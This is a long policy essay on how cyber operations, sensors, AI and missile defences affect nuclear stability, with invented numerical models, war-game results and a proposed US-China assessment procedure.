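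Attacks on warning systems do not always lead to escalation. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. Russia would find the same damage harder to interpret during a war with the United States.

The two sides are also partly discussing different things. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* uses "entanglement" to cover weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that operate together, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces and their command systems. The Atlantic Council's argument is mainly about weapons. A government that lost a few aircraft capable of carrying nuclear bombs may well still be able to see what its enemy is doing, but it would be much less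 certain if it lost its warning satellites.

Deterrence through entanglement also works only if the attacker knows that a system is shared. Acton thought the simplest remedy was to make military planners aware of the problem, so that they would hesitate before attacking such systems and consider innocent explanations if they lost their own. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2018 tried to deter non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems by threatening possible nuclear retaliation. Acton considered the threat disproportionate and feared that enemies would dismiss it as bluster.

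Schneider (2026) observes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that for most of the nuclear age, warning depended on a few satellites that rarely had a conventional mission. Modern sensors are more numerous and more often serve both nuclear and conventional missions. A country that loses several of them can still detect an attack, so an enemy gains less by attacking them and the victim has less reason to panic. But the data now flow into a small number of processing centres that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which makes these centres more valuable targets.

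Schneider uses network theory to predict which nuclear danger each design would make most likely. She defines inadvertent use as a nuclear response to a conventional attack that was not meant to provoke one, and accidental use as nuclear use that happens without anyone deciding on it.

| | A few large hubs | Many small, well-connected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent use | Accidental use |
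| Reserved for nuclear forces | Deliberate use | Most resistant to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Deliberate use appears in the lower left because an attacker who knows exactly what a hub does can be more confident of the effect of disabling it. Separating nuclear from conventional systems, the obvious answer to entanglement, could therefore make a first strike more tempting if the nuclear system still depended on a few hubs. Schneider deduces these outcomes from theory and does not estimate how much more likely each would become.

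### Why secrecy matters in cyber operations

A government can display its missiles to deter an enemy because they still work after the enemy has seen them. If it reveals an intrusion into the enemy's command network, however, the enemy's engineers can repair the weakness. If it keeps the intrusion secret, the enemy goes on believing that its own weapons will work, and may stand firm in a crisis when it would otherwise have backed down.

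Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argued in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that attacks on the computer networks that serve nuclear forces could make nuclear war more likely. They thought that people usually exaggerate the threat of cyberwar, because cyber operations mostly support other kinds of force and achieve little alone. They made an exception for a nuclear crisis in which each side accepts a growing risk of war in the hope that the other will give way. The attacker also has a reason to act quickly, because it may lose its access to the network.

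*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* starts from a standard game in which two countries each choose to stand firm or submit. Some invented scores show how secrecy could change the result. If only one country submits, it loses 10 points and the other gains 10. If both submit, each gets 0, and if both stand firm, there is a nuclear war and each loses 100. In the symmetric equilibrium, each country stands firm 10 per cent of the time, so 1 per cent of crises end in war.

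Suppose that one country secretly believes it has a 90 per cent chance of disabling the other's weapons. It expects to lose only 1 point on average if both stand firm, compared with 10 if it submits, so it always stands firm. The other country does not know this and still stands firm 10 per cent of the time. When both stand firm, the attacker wins if the intrusion works, but there is a nuclear war if it fails.

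| Situation | Both countries stand firm | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 1% | 1% |
| Secret intrusion that works 90% of the time | 10% | 1% |
| Attacker expects 90%, but the intrusion works only 50% of the time | 10% | 5% |

Keeping the intrusion secret makes confrontations ten times as common, but it makes nuclear war more common only in the last case, where the attacker is overconfident. If the attacker revealed the intrusion and the victim believed the claim, the victim would back down but could then repair the weakness before the next crisis.

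Lindsay later emphasised in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* how hard it is to gain remote access to a nuclear command system and control it covertly. This makes a successful attack less likely but overconfidence more dangerous. An attacker cannot fully test its access without risking discovery, so it may not learn that its access was inadequate until the victim tries to fire.

Other scholars doubt that cyber operations cause escalation at all. Schneider reviews studies of past operations, war games and surveys that found little sign of it. Some of these studies suggest that cyber operations can calm a crisis by giving leaders an alternative to violence. The findings are useful for judging cyber operations in general, but they are weaker evidence about nuclear command systems because there is no large public record of attacks on those systems to study.

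Acton warned that a government that discovers an intrusion could mistake spying for preparation for an attack, or the reverse. Schneider is most worried about operations that corrupt data. False information could lead officers to distrust everything they see, which would be especially dangerous if nuclear forces were already on alert. Shutting down a whole command centre would be very difficult, and the effect might not last, since such centres should have backups.

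### A war game with 580 players

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people might behave if they could disable an enemy's nuclear command system, or feared that an enemy could disable theirs. They ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, at eleven locations that included American universities, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American, 16 per cent reported nuclear expertise and 15 per cent reported cyber expertise.

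Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and announced that it had taken control there. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan explaining their choice.

The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they had secret access that would probably let them stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such access to their system. The third group had both the access and the weakness, and the fourth had neither. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The table gives the results of the second scenario.

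| Team's situation | Used its cyber access | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the neighbour's system, own system safe | 82% | 21% |
| Access to the neighbour's system, own system vulnerable | 92% | 11% |
| No access, own system vulnerable | None to use | 0% |
| No access, own system safe | None to use | 0% |

Fear of losing control did not lead vulnerable teams to strike first, and many of their players said it made them more cautious because they doubted their weapons would work. The teams that could launch the cyber attack were more dangerous. Almost 90 per cent of them put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, and several combined the cyber attack with plans for air strikes on the neighbour's nuclear weapons. More than 30 per cent of the teams without access planned a cyber attack on the neighbour's command system anyway.

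Some teams responded to the vulnerability of their command systems by giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or by automating the launch, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. One team told its commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on the command system even if no nuclear weapon had exploded.

The percentages represent small numbers of teams. If the four groups were about the same size, 21 per cent is roughly six teams and 11 per cent roughly three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why about nine teams with access used nuclear weapons and none of the teams without it did.

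The game's design also limits its findings. The researchers deliberately described a cyber weapon far more powerful than any likely to exist, so that if it had no effect, weaker ones probably would not either. It did have an effect, so the game cannot show whether a weaker, more realistic weapon would have the same one. The two countries were equally strong, unlike many real rivals. Teams also played without a live opponent, so they never had to deal with the neighbour's response.

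The game supports Gartzke and Lindsay's fear of overconfident attackers, but it did not test the other half of their argument. That half depends on a victim not knowing it is vulnerable, and every vulnerable team in the game knew that it was. To test it, researchers would have to set two teams against each other, give one secret access that might fail, and see whether the other stood firm. Schneider's 2026 article still cites these games as evidence that cyber weapons make attackers overconfident, but it does not report such a test.

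### How far each power depends on these systems

The United States probably depends on satellites more than any other country, because it expects to fight far from home. Acton found that cost-cutting after the Cold War had left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups, while more of its equipment also served conventional forces. In 2017 the United States began a modernisation programme that devoted more than $77 billion to replacing old command equipment with digital systems. These may work better but give an enemy more software to attack. But American submarines at sea do not need early warning to survive, so a president whose warning system failed would not have to act immediately.

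The American system may seem this weak partly because the United States discloses more about it than Russia and China do about theirs. Acton had too little public information to judge whether the Russian and Chinese systems had gained or lost backups over the same period.

Russia and China can run cables across their own territory, which Schneider considers the most secure way to send orders. But cables cannot reach submarines or moving launchers, so both countries still need radio or satellites for much of their nuclear force.

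In 2019, Russia's warning radars generally could not detect American conventional weapons, so American commanders had little reason to attack the radars. Acton expected this to change if the United States built longer-range conventional ballistic missiles. He also saw a danger in NATO's small presence near the Baltic states. To delay a Russian invasion until reinforcements arrived, the United States would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia, some of which may also serve nuclear forces. Stationing more troops in the region would reduce the need for such strikes, but Russia would see it as a provocation.

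China may have the most to lose from a failure of early warning, because it would probably lose most of its silo missiles unless it launched them on warning. A broken communication link could also keep its surviving mobile launchers from firing. Rather than launch on warning, China could plan to retaliate only after an attack, as it did for decades. This would make it less likely to launch because of a false alarm or a blinded satellite, but it would have to accept losing those silo missiles.

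## How the effects of several technologies combine

A government planning a first strike could use better sensors, cyber attacks and missile defences together, so an assessor has to know how their effects combine. Some technologies act separately, and each removes a share of the warheads that would otherwise get through. Others enable each other, so two together achieve much more than the sum of their separate effects. In a common-cause failure, one fault or attack disables many systems at once because they all depend on the same part.

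In the baseline case, 76 of the invented state's 100 mobile launchers survive a first strike, and about 65 of its warheads arrive.

### Separate effects

Suppose the enemy improves in three ways. New sensors raise its chance of finding each launcher from 0.3 to 0.6, so only 52 launchers survive. Cyber attacks cut the chance that orders arrive to 0.8, and missile defences cut each missile's chance of penetrating them to 0.75.

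| Change | Calculation | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × 0.76 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 65 |
| Better sensors only | 100 × 0.52 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 44 |
| Cyber attacks only | 100 × 0.76 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 55 |
| Missile defences only | 100 × 0.76 × 0.95 × 0.75 | 54 |
| All three | 100 × 0.52 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 31 |

Each of the three changes, happening alone, reduces the number of warheads that arrive by about 21, 10 and 11 respectively. When all three happen together, 31 warheads arrive, rather than the 23 that would be left if the separate losses were added up. The losses overlap because some of the launchers that would have missed their orders have already been destroyed. An analyst who adds up the findings of three separate studies will therefore overestimate the combined loss, but will underestimate it by considering each study only on its own.

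The pressure to fire early grows faster than these figures show. In the baseline, about 86 of the state's warheads would get through if it fired first, 21 more than if it waited. After all three changes, firing first would save its launchers and also avoid the cyber attack, if the enemy planned to start that attack only when it launched its own strike. The missile defences would still work, so about 71 warheads would get through, compared with 31 if the state waited. The gap would almost double to 40.

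### Technologies that enable each other

Multiplying the chances in this way works only if one technology does not change how well another performs. AI and satellites often fail to meet this condition, because faster analysis is more useful when new images arrive more often.

Suppose that either AI or more satellites alone would raise the enemy's chance of finding each launcher from 0.3 to 0.4, but that both together would raise it to 0.7. The number of surviving launchers would fall from 76 to 68 with one technology, a loss of 8, and to 44 with both, a loss of 32. The combined loss is twice the 16 launchers an analyst would get by adding the separate losses.

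Other technologies can help missile defence in a similar way. A defence that can stop only a fixed number of warheads lets fewer through when sensors and cyber attacks have already reduced the number fired.

Technologies that depend on each other are also easier to defeat. If the state fooled the AI or blinded the extra satellites, 68 of its launchers would survive instead of 44. It would recover three-quarters of its losses by defeating whichever technology was easier. With the three separate improvements, however, completely undoing the effect of the cyber attacks would raise the number of arriving warheads only from 31 to 37.

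A combination of technologies can fail when one of them fails, a weakness that Durkalec and colleagues noted in their study for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Software that advises commanders may become useless without reliable surveillance, and a network of sensors achieves little if the software that interprets its data fails. But a state that tries to exploit this weakness may not know whether its countermeasure has worked. The enemy has no reason to reveal that its AI can tell decoys from launchers, so the state may feel safe when it is not. It may also spend heavily to defeat a system that never worked.

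Defenders can combine technologies too. Decoys are much less useful if an attacker can identify the real launchers by their radio signals, and radio silence does not help a launcher that satellites can recognize by its shape. A state that uses both decoys and radio silence may gain more protection than it would expect from testing each alone.

### Common-cause failures

The average chance that an order arrives does not show whether crews would miss it separately or all together, which can be the most important fact about a command system. Suppose cyber attacks reduce the chance that orders arrive to 80 per cent and leave the other chances unchanged. Each surviving crew might have a separate 20 per cent chance of missing the order. Alternatively, all the crews might rely on one network, with a 20 per cent chance that it fails and nobody receives the order.

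| | Each crew's link fails separately | All links fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of warheads that arrive | 55 | 55 |
| Usual range | 45 to 64 | None, or 59 to 78 |
| Chance that none arrive | Practically zero | 20% |

A leader deciding whether to attack this state would still face an 80 per cent chance of suffering about 68 nuclear explosions, which should deter almost anyone. But the state's own government may focus on the 20 per cent chance that it could not retaliate at all. If it plans for the worst, it may put its forces on alert or let local commanders fire without orders. The shared network could therefore make a crisis more dangerous without making a first strike attractive.

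The attacker's calculation changes if it knows more than its victim. If it has discovered that a particular flaw exists, then for the attacker the chance of total failure rises from 20 per cent to near certainty, at least until the victim repairs the flaw.

Adding backup links helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose a state has two links to its launchers, each with a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 4 per cent, and a third such link reduces the chance of losing all three to 0.8 per cent. But if every link runs the same software, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy can disable that software, adding more of these links cannot bring the chance of total failure below 5 per cent, and the state would do better to build one link that does not depend on that software.

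Attackers face the same problem. If an attacker uses one AI program to interpret all its satellite pictures, and there is a one in ten chance that new camouflage fools the program completely, buying more satellites will not reduce that chance. This matters a great deal if the attacker has to destroy almost every launcher at the first attempt.

### AI in cyber attack and defence

Encryption is a possible source of common-cause failure because so many systems use the same few methods. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain encryption methods used to keep the internet secure. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, programmers have to replace these methods and cannot just fix a software bug.

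The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these methods over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers expected attacks to improve. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. It also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that the problem affected anything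 using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. These common methods allow people who have never shared a secret to communicate privately and to check who sent a message.

The danger to a nuclear command system would depend on how it protects its messages. A link does not need RSA to keep its messages private if a courier has delivered the same secret key to both ends. But the networks that handle maintenance, supplies or software updates may still use RSA. An enemy that had recorded years of maintenance messages and could now decrypt them might learn where mobile launchers go and when. In the invented case, this would raise the chance of finding launchers even if every order still got through.

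New cryptographic methods can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. But a state that moved all its command links to one new method would replace one possible common cause of failure with another. Otto's article stresses the ability to change methods quickly more than trust in any single one.

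AI can also make software safer, for example by helping engineers write security proofs. These are mathematical proofs that a program will behave in a certain way, and a computer can check them. Experts have traditionally needed a lot of time to write these proofs, so AI could make them practical for many more programs.

A proof can rule out a whole class of errors, including errors nobody has noticed, but it covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error does not establish that an operator will follow the right procedure. Nor does it establish that the encryption method is sound, since software can carry out a weak method without error. The mathematical weaknesses and the security proofs therefore do not cancel out, because they concern different parts of the same system.

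A simple model of ordinary software flaws shows why AI could favour either side. Suppose a command network has 50 serious flaws, and the attacker needs to find only one that the defender has not fixed. Finding or fixing one flaw does not change the chances of finding or fixing another.

| Situation | Chance that the attacker finds each flaw | Chance that the defender fixes it first | Chance that the attacker has at least one way in |
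|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 2% | 20% | 55% |
| Only the attacker has AI | 20% | 20% | More than 99% |
| Both have AI | 20% | 90% | 64% |
| Both have AI and the defender is more thorough | 20% | 99% | 10% |

In the third case, the defender fixes nine out of ten flaws but is still slightly worse off than before AI. It is much safer only in the last case, where it fixes almost all of them. The result depends heavily on how quickly and completely defenders fix flaws, which is especially difficult with old military equipment that engineers cannot easily update.

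Companies and governments have described this race in similar terms. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports an August letter whose signatories expected complicated AI-assisted attacks to increase in the following months. They also thought AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and urged defenders to use this "defenders' window". In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had warned that advanced AI could speed up both attack and defence.

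The evidence so far is mixed. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that an Anthropic model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to KIRO 7, an American television station. Tom's Hardware later reported a clarification that this had happened in an authorised internal test, in which the model worked with other tools under very specific simulated conditions. The test is good evidence that AI can find ways into important networks, but not that an outsider could do the same to a nuclear command system that is cut off from the internet. CyberScoop cited a report that the threat level across the internet had not materially changed, even though AI had uncovered a great many flaws.

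Defenders can also come to depend too much on a single AI model. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not practically apply the rule by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Tom's Hardware reports. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), some NSA analysts also lost access, although the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions. A legal order thus took the same tool away from many defenders at once, without any enemy attack.

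### Studies of several technologies together

Few researchers have tried to study such combinations in nuclear crises, and Durkalec and colleagues made the most direct attempt. They imagined a conventional war between nuclear powers and followed a leader through five decisions: whether to send nuclear signals, be the first to use a few nuclear weapons, respond to an enemy's limited nuclear use, widen the nuclear attacks, and launch an all-out nuclear war. At each point they considered how technologies likely to matter between 2025 and 2030 might affect the leader's understanding of events, time to deliberate and control over forces. They also weighed the benefits, risks and practical difficulties of each option.

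This gives 30 combinations of decision and factor, and the grid that introduces their framework marks each one with both a plus and a minus. They similarly conclude that there are risks and rewards at all five points. The grid doesn't include probabilities or rules for when each effect would be stronger, so a reader cannot use it to tell whether a particular country is in more danger than before.

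The effects of combining technologies can change during a war. AI-assisted surveillance, very fast missiles with low-yield nuclear warheads, and attacks on satellites and networks could together tempt a leader to strike early. If an enemy had already used a nuclear weapon, the same combination might let that leader respond with a smaller and more precise attack than would otherwise be possible. An assessor would therefore be right to call the combination "destabilising" before any nuclear use, but the label may be wrong afterwards.

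Some capabilities also work only once. If an attacker in the invented case used its secret access to the command network early in the war, and the state then repaired the weakness, a later first strike would leave 37 warheads instead of 31. Other capabilities would be lost in the fighting. An assessment that counts everything a country owns at the start of a war may therefore overestimate what it could combine later. Leaders would also learn which of their systems had worked, and might trust them more or less.

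Durkalec and colleagues thought, however, that a leader who believed an all-out nuclear war was coming might accept quite high error rates in the systems used to find enemy weapons, because even a partly successful strike would destroy some of those weapons. A combination of technologies that is too unreliable to start a war with might then seem good enough to use during one.

For *Deterring or Spiralling?*, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies asked 25 experts from several regions to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how strongly five technologies affected stability in each of eight military tasks. For five of the tasks, the table gives the share of experts who chose 4 or 5. It leaves out directed-energy weapons such as lasers, which received low ratings for most tasks.

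| Task | Hypersonic missiles | Cyber | Space | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming first strike | 68% | 24% | 62% | 24% |
| Disrupting an enemy's targeting and analysis | 16% | 52% | 81% | 66% |
| Disrupting communications | 24% | 81% | 85% | 42% |
| Hiding forces | 4% | 19% | 42% | 28% |
| Delegating launch authority | 0% | 19% | 19% | 42% |

The high ratings for space across different tasks support the view that satellites are a shared weakness. But the survey is so small that one expert's answer moves a result by four or five percentage points, which could account for the difference between 24 and 19 per cent. The ratings also measure only how large an effect is, not whether it is stabilising. Hiding forces better would usually make a first strike less attractive, while giving local commanders authority to launch could make an accident more likely.

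The low ratings for AI and cyber in a first strike show the problem with judging technologies one at a time. Ellison and colleagues explain that experts mostly saw these two as aids to physical attacks, and the value of an aid appears only in combination with other technologies. In the invented case, experts who considered AI alone would find that it exposed 8 more launchers to destruction. If the enemy already had the extra satellites, adding AI would expose another 24. Both figures would be correct, but only the larger one would be useful to a government whose rival had the satellites.

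Marina Favaro of King's College London studied ten technologies in 2021 and tried to make them easier to compare. APLN's *Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Stability*, an article she wrote for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, describes how she used machine learning to sort them into four groups with similar risks:

- **Distort:** deepfakes, and the jamming or faking of satellite signals.
- **Compress:** weapons that destroy satellites, AI-powered cyber operations, hypersonic missiles, spacecraft that approach other spacecraft, and swarms of robots.
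- **Thwart:** directed-energy weapons, which might stop a nuclear attack.
- **Illuminate:** AI and small satellites used for surveillance.

Favaro was most worried about technologies that distort information, because experts thought these technologies could have large effects and were relatively easy to use. She saw AI and small satellites as an opportunity, since they could give leaders a more accurate picture of a crisis.

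Grouping technologies by the risks they pose helps officials choose suitable precautions, but technologies from different groups can be dangerous together. For example, satellites and AI from the "illuminate" group can reassure a government that no attack is coming by monitoring an enemy's missile silos. If they track the enemy's mobile launchers, and the government also has fast missiles from the "compress" group, they could help it carry out a first strike.

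In their *Introduction* to a 2026 collection of essays, Trinkunas and Lin combined sensors, AI, drones and fast missiles in one argument about the survival of nuclear forces. They reasoned from examples and did not try to estimate the size of the effect. They also considered how people would respond to several technologies at once. New weapons can shorten the time for a decision while new sensors increase the amount of information leaders have to absorb. Leaders might be able to manage either change alone, but they would be more likely to rely on mental shortcuts when facing both.

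Trinkunas and Lin also looked at the war in Ukraine, where Russia and its opponents have used cyber operations, satellite intelligence, drones and precise long-range weapons together, and Russia has fired hypersonic missiles. When they wrote, none of this had contributed to nuclear escalation, though they thought it was too early to draw firm lessons. The war is useful evidence against the idea that using these technologies together quickly leads to nuclear war. It is much weaker evidence about a first strike, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not come close to destroying Russia's.

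For a sceptic, one remedy is to use less new technology. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that governments could keep older, hardwired warning and communication systems separate from other networks, with human operators in charge. This would remove some shared causes of failure. But an old system can also have a shared cause of failure if all its cables run through one building or only a few people still know how to repair it.

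### Technologies that arrive at different times

These technologies will not all mature at the same time, as Roberts warned in his 2021 review. Favaro noted that the ten technologies she studied were at different stages of development. Durkalec and colleagues took account of this by limiting their study to the years up to 2030. They expected AI, cyber and space capabilities, autonomous systems and hypersonic missiles to matter by then, but did not expect useful quantum computers or directed-energy weapons for air and missile defence that soon.

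Timing matters most for technologies that enable each other, because the full effect appears only once the last one is in place. Suppose the enemy in the invented case gets its extra satellites in year 3 and its AI in year 7, while the state is developing decoys that halve the enemy's chance of finding each launcher.

| | Launchers that survive if decoys arrive in year 5 | Launchers that survive if decoys arrive in year 9 |
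|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 76 | 76 |
| Years 3 and 4 | 68 | 68 |
| Years 5 and 6 | 84 | 68 |
| Years 7 and 8 | 72 | 44 |
| From year 9 | 72 | 72 |

Both schedules end with 72 surviving launchers, but if the decoys arrive late, there are two years in which only 44 would survive. A forecast for year 10 alone would not show this vulnerable period. A government that expected it might build more launchers or plan to fire on warning, and might continue long after the decoys had solved the problem.

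Roberts's warning is therefore a good reason to reject scenarios in which everything goes wrong at once, but it does not justify studying each technology alone. Satellites, submarines and command networks stay in service for years or decades, so technologies that arrive separately often operate together. Failures with a shared cause can also begin without a new weapon, as soon as several forces adopt the same software.

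Forecasts of when each technology will mature can also miss a different route to the same result. Durkalec and colleagues expected quantum computers to be what would break today's encryption, and most experts did not expect those computers to be useful by 2030. In 2026, AI helped researchers find mathematical weaknesses in some of that encryption without needing a quantum computer, and operators had to bring their plans forward. A schedule based only on progress in quantum computing would have made them overconfident about how long they had.

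## Adapting net assessment from rivalry to shared nuclear risk

Marshall and his staff looked for advantages the United States could use against a rival. That aim made sense for bombers and air defences. But a state that gets better at destroying its rival's nuclear weapons also gives the rival more reason to fire early. An assessor could correctly record each improvement as an American gain and miss that both countries had become less safe.

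In the example of the invented state with 100 mobile launchers, better enemy sensors cut the number of warheads that would arrive after an enemy first strike from 65 to 44. The enemy's assessors would count this as a gain, but the sensors could also change the chance of war and who fires first. If the chance of nuclear war over the next ten years was 2 per cent before the enemy had the sensors, the average number of explosions on the enemy's territory was 1.3 (2 per cent of 65). If the sensors made the state more cautious and halved the chance of war, the average would fall to about 0.4. If they raised the chance to 3 per cent, the average would be about 1.3 again and the enemy would have gained nothing. The enemy would also gain nothing if the chance of war stayed at 2 per cent but fear led the state to fire first in half of all wars, because about 86 warheads would arrive in each war where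 it did so.

These averages overstate the sensors' value because they treat the sixtieth explosion as being as bad as the first. The real disagreement is over whether a counterforce advantage makes war more likely. People who want that advantage and people who fear it can differ on this even when they accept the same estimate of surviving warheads.

### Competition and restraint

A rival may exploit restraint, which is one reason to keep the competitive view. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Mark Schneider's *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026) defends the American decision not to extend it. Schneider argues that an extension would have bound only the United States, because Russia had stopped carrying out the treaty in 2023, and that limits agreed in 2010 took no account of China's growing arsenal.

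Even some advocates of cooperation accept that the rivalry is real. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) of Peking University writes that neither China nor the United States is likely to make unilateral concessions on military AI. He thinks both want to use the technology to change the balance in their favour, not merely to preserve it. An assessment that left out this competition for the sake of good relations would be a poor guide to what either country will do.

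Qi nevertheless fears that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He thinks AI could weaken crisis stability between them. David Gompert and Phillip Saunders, whom Roberts quotes in his review, argued in 2012 that the United States could not escape its growing vulnerability to China on its own. It would need China to agree to mutual restraint, so any bargain would have to serve Chinese interests too. A list of American opportunities would not help officials work out what such a bargain might contain.

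CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers the same conflict for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It advises officials to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination instead of choosing one. It recommends both diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal the technology if China develops it first. Officials who followed both recommendations would need to know which competitive steps would make diplomacy impossible.

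Assessors can keep Marshall's description of the competition if they judge both which side gains an advantage from each development and whether it makes nuclear use more or less likely. Quieter Chinese submarines show why both judgments are necessary. They would reduce an American advantage but also give Beijing less reason to launch its silo missiles on warning, so the United States might be safer despite its smaller advantage.

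### An adapted procedure

The procedure proposed below combines methods that Marshall, Wohlstetter, RAND and others developed for different purposes. It is not an established method.

1. **Choose the states and a crisis.** Assessors fix the date, the dispute and what each side's forces have already done. They should repeat the work for at least one other crisis, because a weakness that matters in a long war at sea may not matter in a surprise attack.
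2. **Map each side's retaliation chain.** They list every step from the first warning to the arrival of a warhead. They mark the equipment that also serves conventional forces and any part whose failure would stop several steps at once.
3. **Assess each side's vulnerability as that side sees it.** They make their own estimate of how many weapons would survive, then a separate estimate of what the government concerned believes. The second should include the worst result that a cautious leader would plan for.
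4. **Enter technologies with dates and countermeasures.** For each technology, they estimate the earliest, likeliest and latest year in which forces could use it in large numbers. They do the same for whatever might defeat it.
5. **Test combinations.** They look for technologies that affect the same part of the chain in the same years, and ask whether one makes another more effective.
6. **Run the crisis with players.** Two teams play against each other, and each sees only what its own government would know, including any mistakes. Assessors run the same crisis with and without the new technologies.
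7. **Report ranges, disagreements and warning signs.** They give both verdicts, explain what the experts could not agree on, and name events that would show the assessment was going wrong.

The Chinese researcher Sun Chenghao has proposed something close to the second step. The proposal appears in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Sun suggests breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into stages to find the specific risks of AI in each. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so China and the United States should look for particular uses that both would rule out.

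The two verdicts could also improve workshops like RAND's, which did not score stability. Participants could rate how much pressure each side would face to fire first, so that officials would see a sensor's dangers alongside its military value.

The third and sixth steps are the hardest to do well. Americans who play Chinese leaders will bring American assumptions, so assessors need specialists on China and, where possible, Chinese participants. Games are useful for finding misunderstandings that the analysts had overlooked, but a few games cannot establish how likely an outcome is.

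### The United States and China to 2036

Suppose China blockades Taiwan in 2031. American and Chinese forces have been fighting at sea for a week, attacking each other's radars and jamming each other's satellites. Neither country has used nuclear weapons.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 3,700 usable warheads in January 2026, of which 1,770 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. China had about 620, with perhaps 34 deployed in this way. The table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the Chinese total by weapon, including 188 warheads for 132 mobile intercontinental missile launchers and 72 for six missile submarines.

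Chinese-language military procurement documents provide evidence about sensors. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) searched more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves and checked the original Chinese. For computing power, *Geopolitics of AI*, by the American research group Epoch AI, estimates each country's share of the AI computing capacity added since 2022.

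| | United States | China | Possible effect in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces | Many deployed warheads, with the most secure on submarines | A smaller force that relies on mobile launchers and silos | China has more reason to fear a disarming strike |
| Sensors | Satellites and aircraft that can search for launchers | A growing effort to find ships and submarines | Each side searches for the forces the other most wants to hide |
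| Computing power | 72% of capacity added since 2022 | About 10% | The United States can search more data, but may lack the right data |
| Satellites | Essential for fighting far from home | Newer warning satellites, with cables for many orders on land | Attacks hurt American operations most and Chinese warning most |
| Command practice | Missiles ready to fire on the president's order | Most warheads in storage until leaders raise the alert | China has to make visible preparations |
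| Tolerance of risk | Plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons if nuclear war begins | A promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but drills for rapid launch | Each may misjudge what the other will do |

China could not disarm the United States in a first strike. Its land-based intercontinental missiles have about 409 warheads, just over one for each of the 400 American missile silos, and an attacker would normally want two. American submarines also carry about 970 warheads. The American weakness is the command system, which a handful of warheads might disable.

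Probasco and colleagues found that many of the Chinese requests concerned the sea. The armed forces wanted to map underwater noise, salinity and temperature, track objects with sonar data, and build a worldwide model of the underwater environment with help from satellites. Other requests were for ways to detect and interfere with satellite communications. The requests are good evidence of the armed forces' priorities, but not of their current capabilities. Many contracts were small, with deadlines of three to six months, and the public requests exclude classified work. An assessor should therefore record submarine detection as a Chinese priority, but treat the date when China might achieve it as very uncertain.

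The American lead in computing power is unusually well documented. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public sources to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese centre will grow by about three-quarters by early 2028. But according to Epoch AI, the size of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so Horinger could still fall further behind.

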